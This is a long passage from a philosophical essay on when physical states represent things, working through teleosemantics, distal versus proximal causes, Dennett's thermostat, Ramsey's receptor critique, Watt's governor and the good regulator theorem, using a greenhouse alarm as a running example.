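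Appealing to functions does not settle whether the network represents the colour or the cats, since training would have rewarded a response to either equally. The same difficulty arises for Fodor's frog when every small, dark, moving thing around it is a fly. The entry on teleological theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two answers that might apply to the network. Nicholas Agar gave the frog's signal the combined content "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes all the properties that helped cause the selection. The equivalent for the network is "black cat", so it would be right to reject a white one. Manolo Martínez proposed that the signal represents the natural kind that explains why the properties so often occur together, which for the frog is something like flies. This works less well for the network, since the cats in the pictures are all black only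 because somebody chose the pictures that way.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" on seeing a rabbit. Quine argued that several translations could fit all the evidence the linguist has. "Rabbit" is the natural one, but the speaker might have meant that there will be a storm tonight, or that an undetached rabbit part is there, meaning a piece still joined to the rest of the rabbit.

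Armstrong applied his definition to the variable that becomes active in the speaker's brain when they say "gavagai". With enough observations, this variable will predict rabbits better than storms, or the reverse, so evidence can decide between those two translations. Situations that separate a rabbit from an undetached rabbit part are much harder to find. Armstrong concluded that the variable is a symbol for both, and he regarded the two as synonyms if no experiment in any environment the speaker would typically meet can distinguish them. A very unusual situation might separate them, but it wouldn't show whether the speaker had meant one of them all along or had just extended the word to a new case.

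One objection to measuring how well X predicts x is that two concepts can differ even when they apply to exactly the same things. A closed figure with three straight sides always has three angles, so no set of environments could separate "three-sided" from "three-angled". Yet a pupil can know that a figure has three sides and still have to count the angles. Similarly, counting the rabbits in a field gives a much smaller number than counting attached parts of rabbits. These concepts differ in what people infer or do with them, which the measure leaves out.

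Armstrong had a partial answer. He thought people with different languages might connect their concepts differently inside while the connection to rabbits stayed the same. The speaker's brain might contain one variable for "part of an animal" and another for "undetached", and one could check whether they become active together with "gavagai". If they did, that would be useful evidence but not proof, since a speaker might think of parts on seeing a rabbit simply because its ears are sticking up out of the grass. Asking the speaker to count would not settle the question either, as Quine pointed out, because the linguist would first have to translate the speaker's words for "how many" and "the same", which also have more than one possible translation.

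How much the objection matters depends on the system. A thermostat doesn't count or draw conclusions, so little is lost by treating two quantities that always occur together as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bergman has defended a similar position on the frog. On this view, the content of the frog's signal is mildly indeterminate, in a way that resembles vagueness, and there are good reasons to think human beliefs don't share the problem. The example of the pupil with the triangle supports this, since people can distinguish sides from angles by how they use each idea.

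### Why the nearer cause matches better

Finding a white cat solves the problem of the black cats, but quantities on one causal chain are harder to separate. Armstrong said that if the door alarm's internal variable means anything, its meaning is far closer to "the circuit is broken" than to "someone is in the greenhouse". He similarly said that once E includes ordinary accidents, the thermostat's internal variable matches the current in its wire much better than the temperature, and that "measuring current is a much better description" than measuring temperature.

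The trouble is that the nearer cause nearly always wins. Let f be the event that an intruder is present, n the event that the door circuit is broken, and R the event that the alarm rings. Suppose that the intruder affects the alarm only through the circuit, and that each event makes the next one more likely. Then

P(R|f) − P(R) = [P(n|f) − P(n)] / [1 − P(n)] × [P(R|n) − P(R)].

The left side is how much an intruder raises the probability of ringing, and the last bracket is how much a broken circuit raises it. The fraction between them is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if an intruder always breaks the circuit, so an intruder cannot raise the probability of ringing by more than a broken circuit does.

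For example, suppose an intruder is present on half of all nights. The circuit responds correctly to whether an intruder is present 90% of the time, and the alarm responds correctly to the circuit 90% of the time. A broken circuit raises the probability of ringing from 0.5 to 0.9, but an intruder raises it only to 0.82. The ringing carries 0.531 bits of information about the circuit and 0.320 bits about the intruder. By the data processing inequality, it can never carry more information about the intruder than about the circuit.

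Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, asked whether any theory that fixes content by probabilities alone can avoid this result. A satisfactory theory had to be able to assign the content "dog" instead of "dog or fox", and also instead of a nearer cause such as a state of the retina. None of the eight simple theories they examined, or the 240 combinations of them, could do both. Theories that used correlation or mutual information also could not assign "dog" instead of the nearer cause.

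Only one of the eight theories could pick out the farther cause. It assigns a state the content that is most probable given that state. In Roche and Sober's numerical example, this probability was 0.676 for the farther cause, which was the intended content, and 0.632 for the nearest cause. But the farther cause had an advantage, because it was already more probable before taking the state into account, at 0.252 against 0.151. The theory also has to prefer "dog or fox" to "dog", because given a state, one of the two animals is always more likely to be present than a dog is. Roche and Sober found another measure, based on the squares of the probabilities, that passed both tests, though they called it strange-looking. It failed when they added the reasonable requirement that dogs and foxes should each make the state more likely.

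Armstrong's reason for saying that the alarm tracks its circuit also applies to people. When the guard sees someone in the greenhouse, the light on his retina matches his internal state at least as well as the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories makes the same point about hearing a dog, where the causal chain includes the eardrum and a small bone in the middle ear. These intermediate causes are also present in normal conditions, so appealing to normal conditions doesn't rule them out. Roche and Sober quote an example from Artiga and Sebastián about a brain area that scientists usually take to represent faces. If neurons earlier in the visual pathway are active whenever a face is in view, a purely statistical theory implies that this area represents those neurons.

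Most people would reject the conclusion that the guard is only ever aware of his own retina. When he walks towards the person, his action is directed at them rather than at the light reaching his eyes. Anyone who rejects the conclusion needs a reason beyond the scores, and must then check whether that reason also implies that the door alarm tracks intruders.

Conditional entropy, Armstrong's alternative to mutual information, does not settle which external quantity a variable stands for. Suppose an occupied greenhouse produces one of four images on the guard's retina, an empty one produces one of four others, and all eight are equally likely. The guard registers only whether someone is there. His state then leaves no uncertainty about the person's presence but 2 bits about the image, so by this measure it matches the person's presence better. This is only because presence is a coarser quantity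 than the image. If we instead consider whether the image is one of the four that include a person, the guard's state leaves no uncertainty about that either.

### Several routes to one cause

Dretske (1986) discussed ocean bacteria that cannot live in water with much oxygen. Each contains tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north, and following them takes the bacterium down to the sediment, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This seems to be a natural case of error if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. But their function could equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. According to Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Dretske accepted that an organism with only one way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous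 capacity for misrepresentation".

An organism may have several ways of detecting the same thing, much as a greenhouse owner could connect one bell to both a door alarm and a camera. Suppose someone breaks in on half of all nights, by the door and by the window equally often. The door alarm detects everyone who uses the door, the camera detects everyone who uses the window, and neither gives false alarms. The bell then carries 1 bit of information about intruders but only 0.311 bits about the door circuit, because it also rings when someone enters by the window and the circuit is intact. In this case, the bell carries more information about a distant cause than about a nearer one. The data processing inequality still holds, because the circuit is no longer the only link between the intruder and the bell.

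Dretske saw that this was not enough. The bell matches the quantity "the circuit is broken or the camera has detected someone" just as well as it matches intruders. A bacterium that could also sense light would have the same problem, since its state might indicate "magnetic north or reduced light".

His solution was learning. Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or sound and can learn new signs of one, such as its smell. At any given time, a finite list of sensory patterns can put the rat in its "snake" state, but the list keeps changing, and only the snake stays the same. The wealthy watcher in the greenhouse resembles this rat because she can always add another camera or hire more onlookers. The door alarm cannot gain new ways of detecting things, so on this approach Armstrong's verdict still holds for the alarm but does not extend to people.

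The changing list is the weak point, because one could say that the rat's state represents this month's list this month and a longer list next month, particularly if learning gives a state new functions. Garson replies that the mechanism's function is to produce the state in response to whatever signs the animal happens to learn, and that no mechanism has the function of producing it in response to any particular list. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, a reply to Garson, Schulte (2022) argues that the approach fails for two reasons, one empirical and the other concerning functions that change.

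Innate perception is another problem for the view that only states that can acquire new triggers represent distant things. On this view, an animal born able to see predators, but unable to learn new signs of them, would not represent them at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement in 1988, although he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. This left open which external quantity an innate state stands for.

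### Simple quantities and selected functions

Another reply is to prefer the cause with the simplest description. "A person is in the greenhouse" is short, whereas a list of every pattern of light a person might cast on the guard's retina would be enormous. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte, 2018) develops a theory of this kind for sensory perception. As Garson explains it, the content of a perception is the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the causes it has the function of responding to. The theory requires a mechanism that keeps a perception stable while the pattern on the senses changes, as when a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches.

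A preference for simple quantities explains why people might treat the guard and the door alarm differently. For the guard, the nearer cause can only be described by a long list, while the farther one is simple. The alarm's nearer cause is a single broken circuit, which is at least as simple as an intruder, so the preference gives no reason to choose the intruder instead. Garson objects that the preference is ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to avoid the long lists and does not derive it from a deeper principle. He thinks Dretske's solution is better because it relies on a fact about how some animals learn.

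Neander tried to derive the right cause from the history of selection. Let R be a state that a sensory system produces, C a cause out in the world, and Q a nearer cause on the same chain. On her theory, R represents C and not Q if two things hold:

1. Selection favoured the system because it produced R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured producing R in response to Q, this was because responding to Q was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

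A toad's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to prey, not the other way around, so its states stand for prey. The same reasoning, with designers' purposes in place of natural selection, leads to the opposite of Armstrong's conclusion about the thermostat. Its designers made it respond to current as a means of responding to the room's temperature, so its variable stands for that temperature, but only because of what they wanted.

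Schulte argued that Neander's condition can pick out a cause that is too remote. Suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads snap at red insects because they need potassium. Responding to red would then have been a means of responding to potassium, so by this condition the toad's visual state would represent potassium. But Neander wanted such states to represent visible features, such as size, shape and colour. Schulte therefore added that, where two causes are equally natural, the content is the more immediate one, which here is the colour. Garson sees this as a separate problem, because the toad's state is about the insect in either case and the dispute is only over which property of the insect it represents.

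On Millikan's theory, a state can represent something even further removed from what it responds to. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, creatures that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state represents a place with fewer snorf, because climbing the hill helped the kimu only if there were fewer snorf there. Pietroski pointed out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. The kimu might never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one.

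Millikan accepted this consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that what causes a representation can differ from what it represents. For example, a tortoise can represent food even though it cannot see that something is nutritious. Neander's theory gives the kimu's state the content "red", which fits the flag experiment better, since the kimu follow the colour wherever it goes.

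Under function theories, a variable can therefore stand for something beyond the retina, but the theories differ on how far beyond. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argued that no existing theory had solved this kind of indeterminacy and proposed a version of function theory that relies on explanation.

### The waterfall

Every candidate so far has had some causal connection with X. In *Finding the variables*, a sequel to his 2018 essay, Armstrong pointed out that if x is unrestricted, one can find an x to match any X. For the guard who looks into the greenhouse, one could define x as "there is an intruder whom the guard can see, or a mannequin that fools him, or a gas that gives him delusions", adding everything else he would mistake for an intruder and excluding every intruder whose disguise works. The guard would never be wrong about this quantity.

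A quantity unrelated to the greenhouse can also match the guard's belief. Suppose a nearby waterfall is so chaotic that it never takes exactly the same state twice. Someone records its state on one list each time the guard believes there is an intruder, and on a second list each time he believes there isn't. They then define x as "the waterfall is in one of the states on the first list". This x matches the guard's belief on every recorded occasion. Armstrong credited the argument to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and explained that the match comes entirely from the complicated definition.

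He therefore put two conditions on x. Its definition should have low complexity and should make sense without direct or indirect knowledge of X. The list of waterfall states fails the first condition because it needs at least one new entry each time the guard looks in. If he looks in 1,000 times, the list has to record 1,000 of his beliefs, while the definition "a person is in the greenhouse" stays the same length. The quantity "whatever makes the guard think there is an intruder" also has a short definition, so only the second condition excludes it.

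The waterfall also can't be used in practice to find out what the guard believes. On the next night it will be in a state that is on neither list, so nobody can say whether x is true until they have asked the guard. For earlier nights, the notes alone are enough to find out what the guard believed.

Armstrong allowed some exceptions to the second condition. If X is a person's estimate of whether a swan is nearby, it may be useful to compare how well X matches "swan" and "white swan" to see whether the person counts black swans as swans. The analyst considers a second quantity because of something about X, but this is harmless because both quantities are simple and anyone can understand them without having met the person.

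The two conditions also help with the guard's retina. A full list of light patterns is too complex, and "the patterns that make the guard think of a person" depends on X. Another candidate, "a pattern of light that came from a person", is short, does not mention the guard's beliefs, and matches them slightly better than "a person" does, since he cannot see people who are hidden. Rejecting it requires saying how much extra complexity a slightly better match is worth, which Armstrong did not do. The door circuit easily meets both conditions, so they give no reason to say that the alarm tracks intruders instead.

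Complexity also depends on the language used to measure it. A language with a single word for the listed states of the waterfall would make the contrived quantity simple. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a similar point. Something is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. The definition is clumsy in English, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

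Computer scientists have a partial answer. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. This is enough to deal with the waterfall, because its list keeps growing and eventually exceeds any fixed amount. It helps much less in deciding between "a person" and "light from a person", because both are short and the choice of language could determine which is shorter.

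The language of physics favours near causes, so it isn't a neutral choice. It can describe a current in a wire briefly, but nobody knows how to define a human being in its terms. English has the single word "person" because English-speakers care about people and talk about them constantly. Using English gives the sensible answer for the guard, but it brings human interests into a definition that was supposed to work without an interpreter. The "natural" causes in Schulte's theory also bring in human interests, unless we can define "natural" in a way that doesn't depend on us. Armstrong's later essay in effect accepted this dependence, since it compared one agent's symbols with features of another agent's model of the world.

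### Choosing the internal variable

Even with a sensible x, we still have to decide what counts as X. Armstrong imagined a superintelligence that has access to everything a person senses and could use it to estimate the temperature very accurately. The estimate is a function of the person's internal state, so it appears to qualify as an internal variable, and it would match the temperature far better than the person's own feeling that it is rather hot. Armstrong thought this would probably remain true even if the superintelligence could use only the person's short-term memory or conscious states.

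The person doesn't know the temperature this accurately, because nothing in them uses the superintelligence's estimate. They would take off a coat because they felt hot, whatever the superintelligence had worked out. The same problem arises with simple devices. A clever engineer might be able to work out from tiny fluctuations in a thermostat's current when somebody switches on the kettle, but the thermostat's switch doesn't respond to those fluctuations, so it makes little sense to say that the thermostat has a variable for kettles.

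For this reason, Armstrong said that one should choose X by finding out how the person uses or implements a concept, without looking at how well the result matches x. In a program, one can start with the named variables. In a person, one can look for the parts of the brain that become active when someone asks "Are you feeling hot?", and for the parts that go with the answer "yes". He treated the answer as evidence about the feeling, because people often say they feel hot when they do, but not as the feeling itself.

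A variable's name can be misleading, because a programmer can call a variable "temperature" and store the date in it. A safer test of what the variable stands for is to change its value and watch what the rest of the program does. If raising the value makes the program turn off the heating, that is a better reason than the name to compare it with the temperature.

Armstrong mentioned some harder cases. A person who has trained in estimating temperature will probably have a fairly accurate internal estimate, and one can check that they have access to it by asking them to write it down. An untrained person can also improve slightly on the bare feeling, for instance by allowing for a fever, but it isn't clear whether that estimate was there already or the person made it up to answer the question. Another person may have a good instinct for who is trustworthy but hardly ever use it in conscious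 judgements. One could treat the instinct as a variable that matches trustworthiness well, or as one of several inputs to a conscious judgement that matches trustworthiness badly. Choosing by role doesn't give a single answer, because the instinct has only a small role.

### Testing a match and searching for one

According to *Finding the variables*, the method is suitable for checking how well X and x match when someone has defined them in another way. For example, Armstrong judged a trained person's guess to be a somewhat good estimate of the temperature. But he warned that the method "all falls apart" if one adjusts X or x to improve the correlation.

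If an analyst keeps adjusting x, the best match will be something like the waterfall list, or X under another name. If the analyst keeps adjusting X, the result will be the superintelligence's estimate, which is evidence of what the superintelligence can do with the person's senses. In either case, a high score is almost no evidence about the system, because an analyst with enough freedom could get one even for an iron railing.

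A search through many quantities can turn up a perfect match by chance. Suppose an analyst compares a ten-night record of an alarm with 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no quantities, each as random as a coin toss. Any particular quantity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on all ten nights, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. A perfect match would be strong evidence if the analyst had named the quantity in advance, but one found by searching needs to be tested on new nights.

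Usher's theory is open to the same criticism, because it defines the content of a state as the best match found in a search. He limited the candidates to things that cause the state, which excludes the waterfall but not nearby causes or needlessly specific ones. Data from new nights would not rule these out, because they really do match the state better.

Someone who practises with a thermometer until their guesses get better also brings X closer to x. This improvement is not suspect, because the person has changed, whereas the superintelligence can produce a better estimate from a person who has learned nothing.

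## Whether a thermostat represents anything

Philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat represents anything, even when they agree that an iron railing, whose length also varies with air temperature, does not. On a liberal view, the thermostat's states have some content, though far less than human beliefs. On a restrictive view, they have none, because representing something requires more than responding to it. McCarthy and Searle took opposite sides without saying exactly where content begins, and later philosophers have proposed several answers.

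### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defended a liberal view of belief based on what he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively. Using the strategy is a choice, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements of the hand and voice would have placed the same stock order.

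The strategy seems to work on everything. If we suppose that the lectern in Dennett's lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excluded the lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing and had made up the beliefs to fit. The thermostat is a slightly better case, because someone who has never seen inside one can still predict that it will turn on the boiler when the room gets cold.

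Dennett first granted the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then withdrew most of what he had granted, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It can believe only that some A is too F or too G, and that to make A more F it should do K, where the letters stand for nothing specific. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states concern a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler.

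Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it finds out that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. These additions need more internal structure, and each internal state now takes part in more inferences. The enriched device would be useless for controlling a water tank, because a tank has no occupants to keep warm and needs water rather than fuel. As the additions accumulate, fewer interpretations of the device's states fit how it works. Eventually only one is left in practice, although Dennett accepted that others always remain possible in principle.

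This makes content a matter of degree. The simple thermostat's state could be about a cold room, a low tank or a slow train. Adding the eye rules out the tank and the train, and adding the geography rules out some rooms. Each addition removes only some of the remaining interpretations, so no single one turns a device without content into one with content. By the same reasoning, the greenhouse's door alarm has very little content, since its circuit would work unchanged on a refrigerator or a safe. The heat camera has somewhat more because it detects only warm things roughly the size of a person, though it could also be used to detect seals on a beach.

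Counting interpretations shows how much of the match depends on the device's own organisation and how much on where somebody installed it, which a correlation score does not show. It is less useful for separating near causes from far ones. The enriched thermostat would work just as well if an engineer replaced the room with equipment that sent the right signals to its eye and ear, so "the room is cold" and "signals of the kind a cold room sends" both remain possible interpretations, whatever is added to the device.

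Another response accepts the intentional stance only where it unifies facts that otherwise have nothing in common. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation is likely to cover all those episodes and nothing else, but the description "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" unifies them. A thermostat does not qualify, because the bending of one strip explains every closing of its switch. McCarthy's point that different thermostats contain different mechanisms offers a partial defence, since talk of beliefs does unify the different models. But "a device that turns on the heat below the setting" unifies them just as well.

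### Receptors and causal relays

The philosopher William Ramsey asks anyone who calls a physical state a representation to explain how it functions as one within the system. He calls this the job description challenge. Ward (2026) explains that the challenge separates the question of what makes a state function as a representation from questions that arise only once we assume it is one.

Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that a popular notion of representation, which he calls the receptor notion, fails the challenge. This notion holds that a state represents a condition if that condition regularly and reliably causes it. According to Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey thinks scientists rely on this notion when they attribute representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the prey detectors of Venus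 flytraps. But pulling a gun's trigger also regularly and reliably moves the firing pin, so by this standard the pin would represent the state of the trigger. Smoke would also represent fire, and rusting iron would represent water and oxygen. Ramsey considers these results absurd.

Ramsey would describe such states as causal relays instead of representations. Sprevak, reviewing Ramsey's book, explains that on this proposal cognitive science could continue much as before without talk of representation, because that talk adds nothing to most of its explanations. The door alarm fits the proposal, since anyone who knows how its circuit works understands the alarm completely. The heat camera has a longer causal chain, because it has to pick out size and temperature before it triggers anything. But if it then only sets off a siren, Ramsey can call it a complicated relay.

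The alarm has the function of responding to intruders, whereas smoke has no function. This difference does not fully answer Ramsey's objection, which he also aims at Dretske's theory of functions. A gun's designer intends the firing pin to move when someone pulls the trigger. If the gun falls on the floor and goes off, the pin has moved without a pull even though it is in perfect working order, yet nobody says that it has misrepresented the trigger. Having a function explains how a part can go wrong, but more is needed to explain why going wrong should count as misrepresentation.

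In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi agrees that the consequences are absurd but rejects a different premise. He doubts that Ramsey charitably describes what cognitive scientists are doing when they call something a representation. If they have a better notion in mind, the firing pin example counts against the receptor notion without showing that their practice is mistaken. Even so, the better notion might still exclude the thermostat.

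Ward suggests that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can also occur without the particular behaviours it directs. The bend in a simple thermostat's strip fails this requirement because it can only open or close a single switch. A guard who believes that someone is in the greenhouse can shout, telephone the police, hide, or decide that it is only the gardener. Connecting the strip to a display and a buzzer as well as to the boiler would add two more effects, but all three would follow automatically. What the guard does depends on his other beliefs and on what he wants, and a description of him as a set of relays would have to include all of these.

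### Constancy and robust tracking

The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that representation begins with perception. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he distinguishes perceiving something from merely registering information about it, and even a bacterium can do the latter. Perception involves constancy, the ability to track a feature of the world while the stimulation it causes changes. A lump of coal in sunshine can send more light to the eye than a sheet of white paper in a dim room, but the coal still looks black and the paper white.

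Burge's reason is that if a state simply follows the stimulation at the sensor, then the stimulation, the response and the usefulness of the response explain everything the system does. Adding that the state is about something further away explains nothing more. With constancy, many different patterns of stimulation produce the same state because they share a distant cause, so an account of how the visual system works has to mention that cause, in this case the coal's darkness. Schulte used constancy to decide which cause a perception represents, whereas Burge uses it to decide whether there is any representation. As *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* notes, Burge rejects reducing representation to information, so he offers constancy as a mark of representation and not as a way to define it in simpler terms.

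The door alarm has no constancy, because it responds to any broken circuit and to nothing else. Armstrong described the heat camera as responding to things of roughly human size, which leaves open whether it has constancy. If it measures only the height of the warm patch in its image, it cannot distinguish a person 1.8 metres tall at a distance of 6 metres from a cat 30 centimetres tall at 1 metre, because both produce patches of the same height. If it also estimated distance and corrected for it, it would have a simple form of size constancy, giving the same result for a person near the lens and a person by the far wall, and a different result for the cat.

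That correction takes little more than one multiplication, and it seems odd that a multiplication could turn a relay into a perceiver. Burge's defenders could answer that the amount of programming doesn't matter, because the correction changes what an explanation of the camera has to mention. This seems right, since constancy gives a principled reason to include the person in that explanation, and nothing in the door alarm does. But Ramsey could still say that the corrected signal only triggers a siren, so constancy does more to explain what the signal would be about than to meet his challenge.

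In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny approached the problem through evolution, contrasting detection systems, which respond to a single cue, with robust tracking, which uses several. Some ants recognise their dead by the smell of oleic acid, and will carry a living nestmate to the refuse heap if an experimenter has dabbed it with the acid. An animal that also used movement or touch would be much harder to fool.

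A single cue is enough when it reliably accompanies what a system needs to track. It fails in what Sterelny called hostile environments, where other organisms benefit from hiding or faking the cue. Prey animals evolve camouflage, and some female fireflies imitate the flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. Weather can also mislead an animal, but it doesn't adapt to the animal reading it. According to Sterelny, hostile environments help explain why some animals evolved ways of tracking the same thing through many cues.

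This also helps explain why the greenhouse's watchers differ so much. Usually nobody is trying to deceive a thermostat, so one cue is normally enough, although a child with a candle can cause a false reading. Burglars can find out which cues the alarm and the camera use, then avoid the alarm by entering through the window or block the camera by painting its lens. A bell connected to both devices would track people more robustly than either device alone. The human guard is far more robust still, because he can notice the paint and walk inside to check.

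Robust tracking comes in degrees, so Sterelny's contrast fits a graded view better than a sharp line. Robust tracking is also only part of his account of belief. Like Ward, he gave special importance to states that are not tied to a particular response. A bell with two triggers is closer to the guard in how robustly it tracks, but it still has only one response, like the door alarm.

### The governor of a steam engine

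James Watt's centrifugal governor, a machine with no wires or symbols, is a test case for these views. It keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed as the load changes. A vertical spindle turns at a speed proportional to the flywheel's. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing outwards and upwards as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the engine's steam valve. If the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. If a heavier load slows the engine, the arms drop, the valve opens and more steam comes in.

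At a steady speed, and ignoring friction and the weight of the linkage, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle follows from

cos θ = g / (lω²),

where l is the length of the arm, ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, 50 turns a minute gives an angle of about 44 degrees and 60 turns gives about 60 degrees. The angle could therefore serve as an internal variable X, with the speed of the engine as the external quantity x.

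In 1995, Tim van Gelder argued that Watt's governor contains no representations and offered it as a better guide to the mind than the digital computer. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor does represent the engine's speed, because it stands in for the speed and controls the valve in that role.

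Van Gelder pointed out that the usual explanations of Watt's governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks the missing word doesn't matter, as long as the explanation relies on one state standing in for another. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added arms that convert the speed into an angle, which the valve can use. The machine is so simple that people don't bother to say the angle stands in for the speed. Van Gelder also objected that a mere correlation between angle and speed would not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agrees, but he thinks the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing.

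Van Gelder then denied that the angle of the arms even correlates adequately with the speed. The formula holds only when the speed is steady, and at other times the arms lag behind. If the spindle suddenly went from 50 to 60 turns a minute, the arms would still be near 44 degrees for a moment, and the valve would still be set for 50. Bechtel treats this as a brief misrepresentation, which anyone who believes in representations has to expect when a signal takes time to form. His answer is convincing, since a lag in a person's perception of a moving car does not show that the person does not perceive it.

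Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms determine each other at the same time, with the angle acting through the valve. He considered this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no conflict, because something can stand in for a quantity while also helping to change it. A thermostat's strip also helps to change the temperature it responds to, yet this has never been the main reason for denying that the strip represents the room.

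Tonneau suggests that the two men disagreed mainly because they had different concepts of representation. That explains much of the dispute, but the firing pin still poses a problem for Bechtel's concept. Pulling a trigger cannot set off a cartridge directly either, so a gunsmith inserts a pin that turns the pull into a blow. If the governor's arms are a representation because they were put there to pass on an influence in a usable form, the pin seems to be one too. The arms are a better candidate than the pin because their range of angles corresponds systematically to a range of speeds, as the honeybee's dance corresponds to distances, so one can say by how much the angle is wrong. But someone who considers the arms only a relay can accept that some relays are continuous.

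### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) seems to offer a much stronger argument for the liberal view. If the title were literally true, every successful thermostat and governor would be a model of what it controls. Conant and Ashby also concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it succeeds in regulating its owner's survival.

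Their theorem concerns a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z. For a heated room, S could be the weather, R the setting of the heating and Z the resulting temperature. S and R together determine Z. Each state of S has a fixed probability, and the regulator is described by how likely it is to take each action in each state of S. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that the outcome is as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state of S, which makes R a function of S.

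The proof depends on the fact that shifting probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy. Suppose that cold and mild nights are equally common. On mild nights the heating stays off and the room is at 20 degrees. On cold nights the room is at 20 degrees with the heating on and 12 with it off, and the regulator decides by tossing a coin. The room is then at 20 degrees on three nights out of four, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.811 bits. Heating more often on cold nights lowers the entropy, which falls to 0 if the regulator always heats on those nights. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state of S. It might still toss a coin between two actions that lead to the same outcome, for instance if the room has two identical radiators. Always choosing one of them is simpler and makes no difference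 to the temperature, so the simplest optimal regulator does not toss coins.

This is much weaker than the slogan. The regulator that tosses a coin between radiators is as successful as any other, but its actions are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and described such regulators as unnecessarily complex, so the theorem does not cover every good regulator. "Good" is also an odd description, since low entropy requires only a steady outcome, and a furnace that always kept the house at exactly 40 degrees would be optimal.

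The word "model" is the largest exaggeration, because a function of S can have the same value for every state of S. Suppose a deep cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as the heating is off. A switch that is permanently off is then a simple and optimal regulator, and its state is a function of the weather only in the trivial sense that it is off in every kind of weather. The switch carries 0 bits of mutual information about the weather, so it has a weaker claim to be a model of the weather than the railing has to represent temperature.

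The theorem also does little to show whether a brain or a thermostat represents anything, because it does not address how a regulator gets information about S. Conant and Ashby discussed this separately. A thermostat reacts to errors, since the room has to cool before the heating comes on. They considered this primitive compared with reacting to causes, which a cow can do. If a stream of ice-cold air blows over the cow, nerves in its skin register the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor could also act before the room cools. The sensor would improve what the thermostat can respond to, but the theorem applies with or without it.

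### Beliefs for every successful regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a successor to the theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, using a different idea of a model. Conant and Ashby looked for a model in how the regulator's actions mirror the system, whereas in the newer theorem a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from sensor readings.

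In simplified notation, let X be the state of the agent and x the state of its environment. At each step, X determines what the agent does, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent's new state depends on X and the reading. An observer chooses a goal G, the set of pairs (X, x) that count as satisfactory. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset K such that a system that starts in K never leaves it.

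The belief that the observer attributes to the agent in state X is the set of environment states compatible with K:

B(X) = {x : (X, x) is in K}.

For B(X) to count as a belief, it has to change in a reasonable way. Suppose someone knows how the environment works but knows only that x is in B(X). After the agent acts, they work out which states could have resulted and discard those that do not fit the new reading. The belief attributed to the agent's new state must include every remaining state. It may also include others, which allows the agent to forget.

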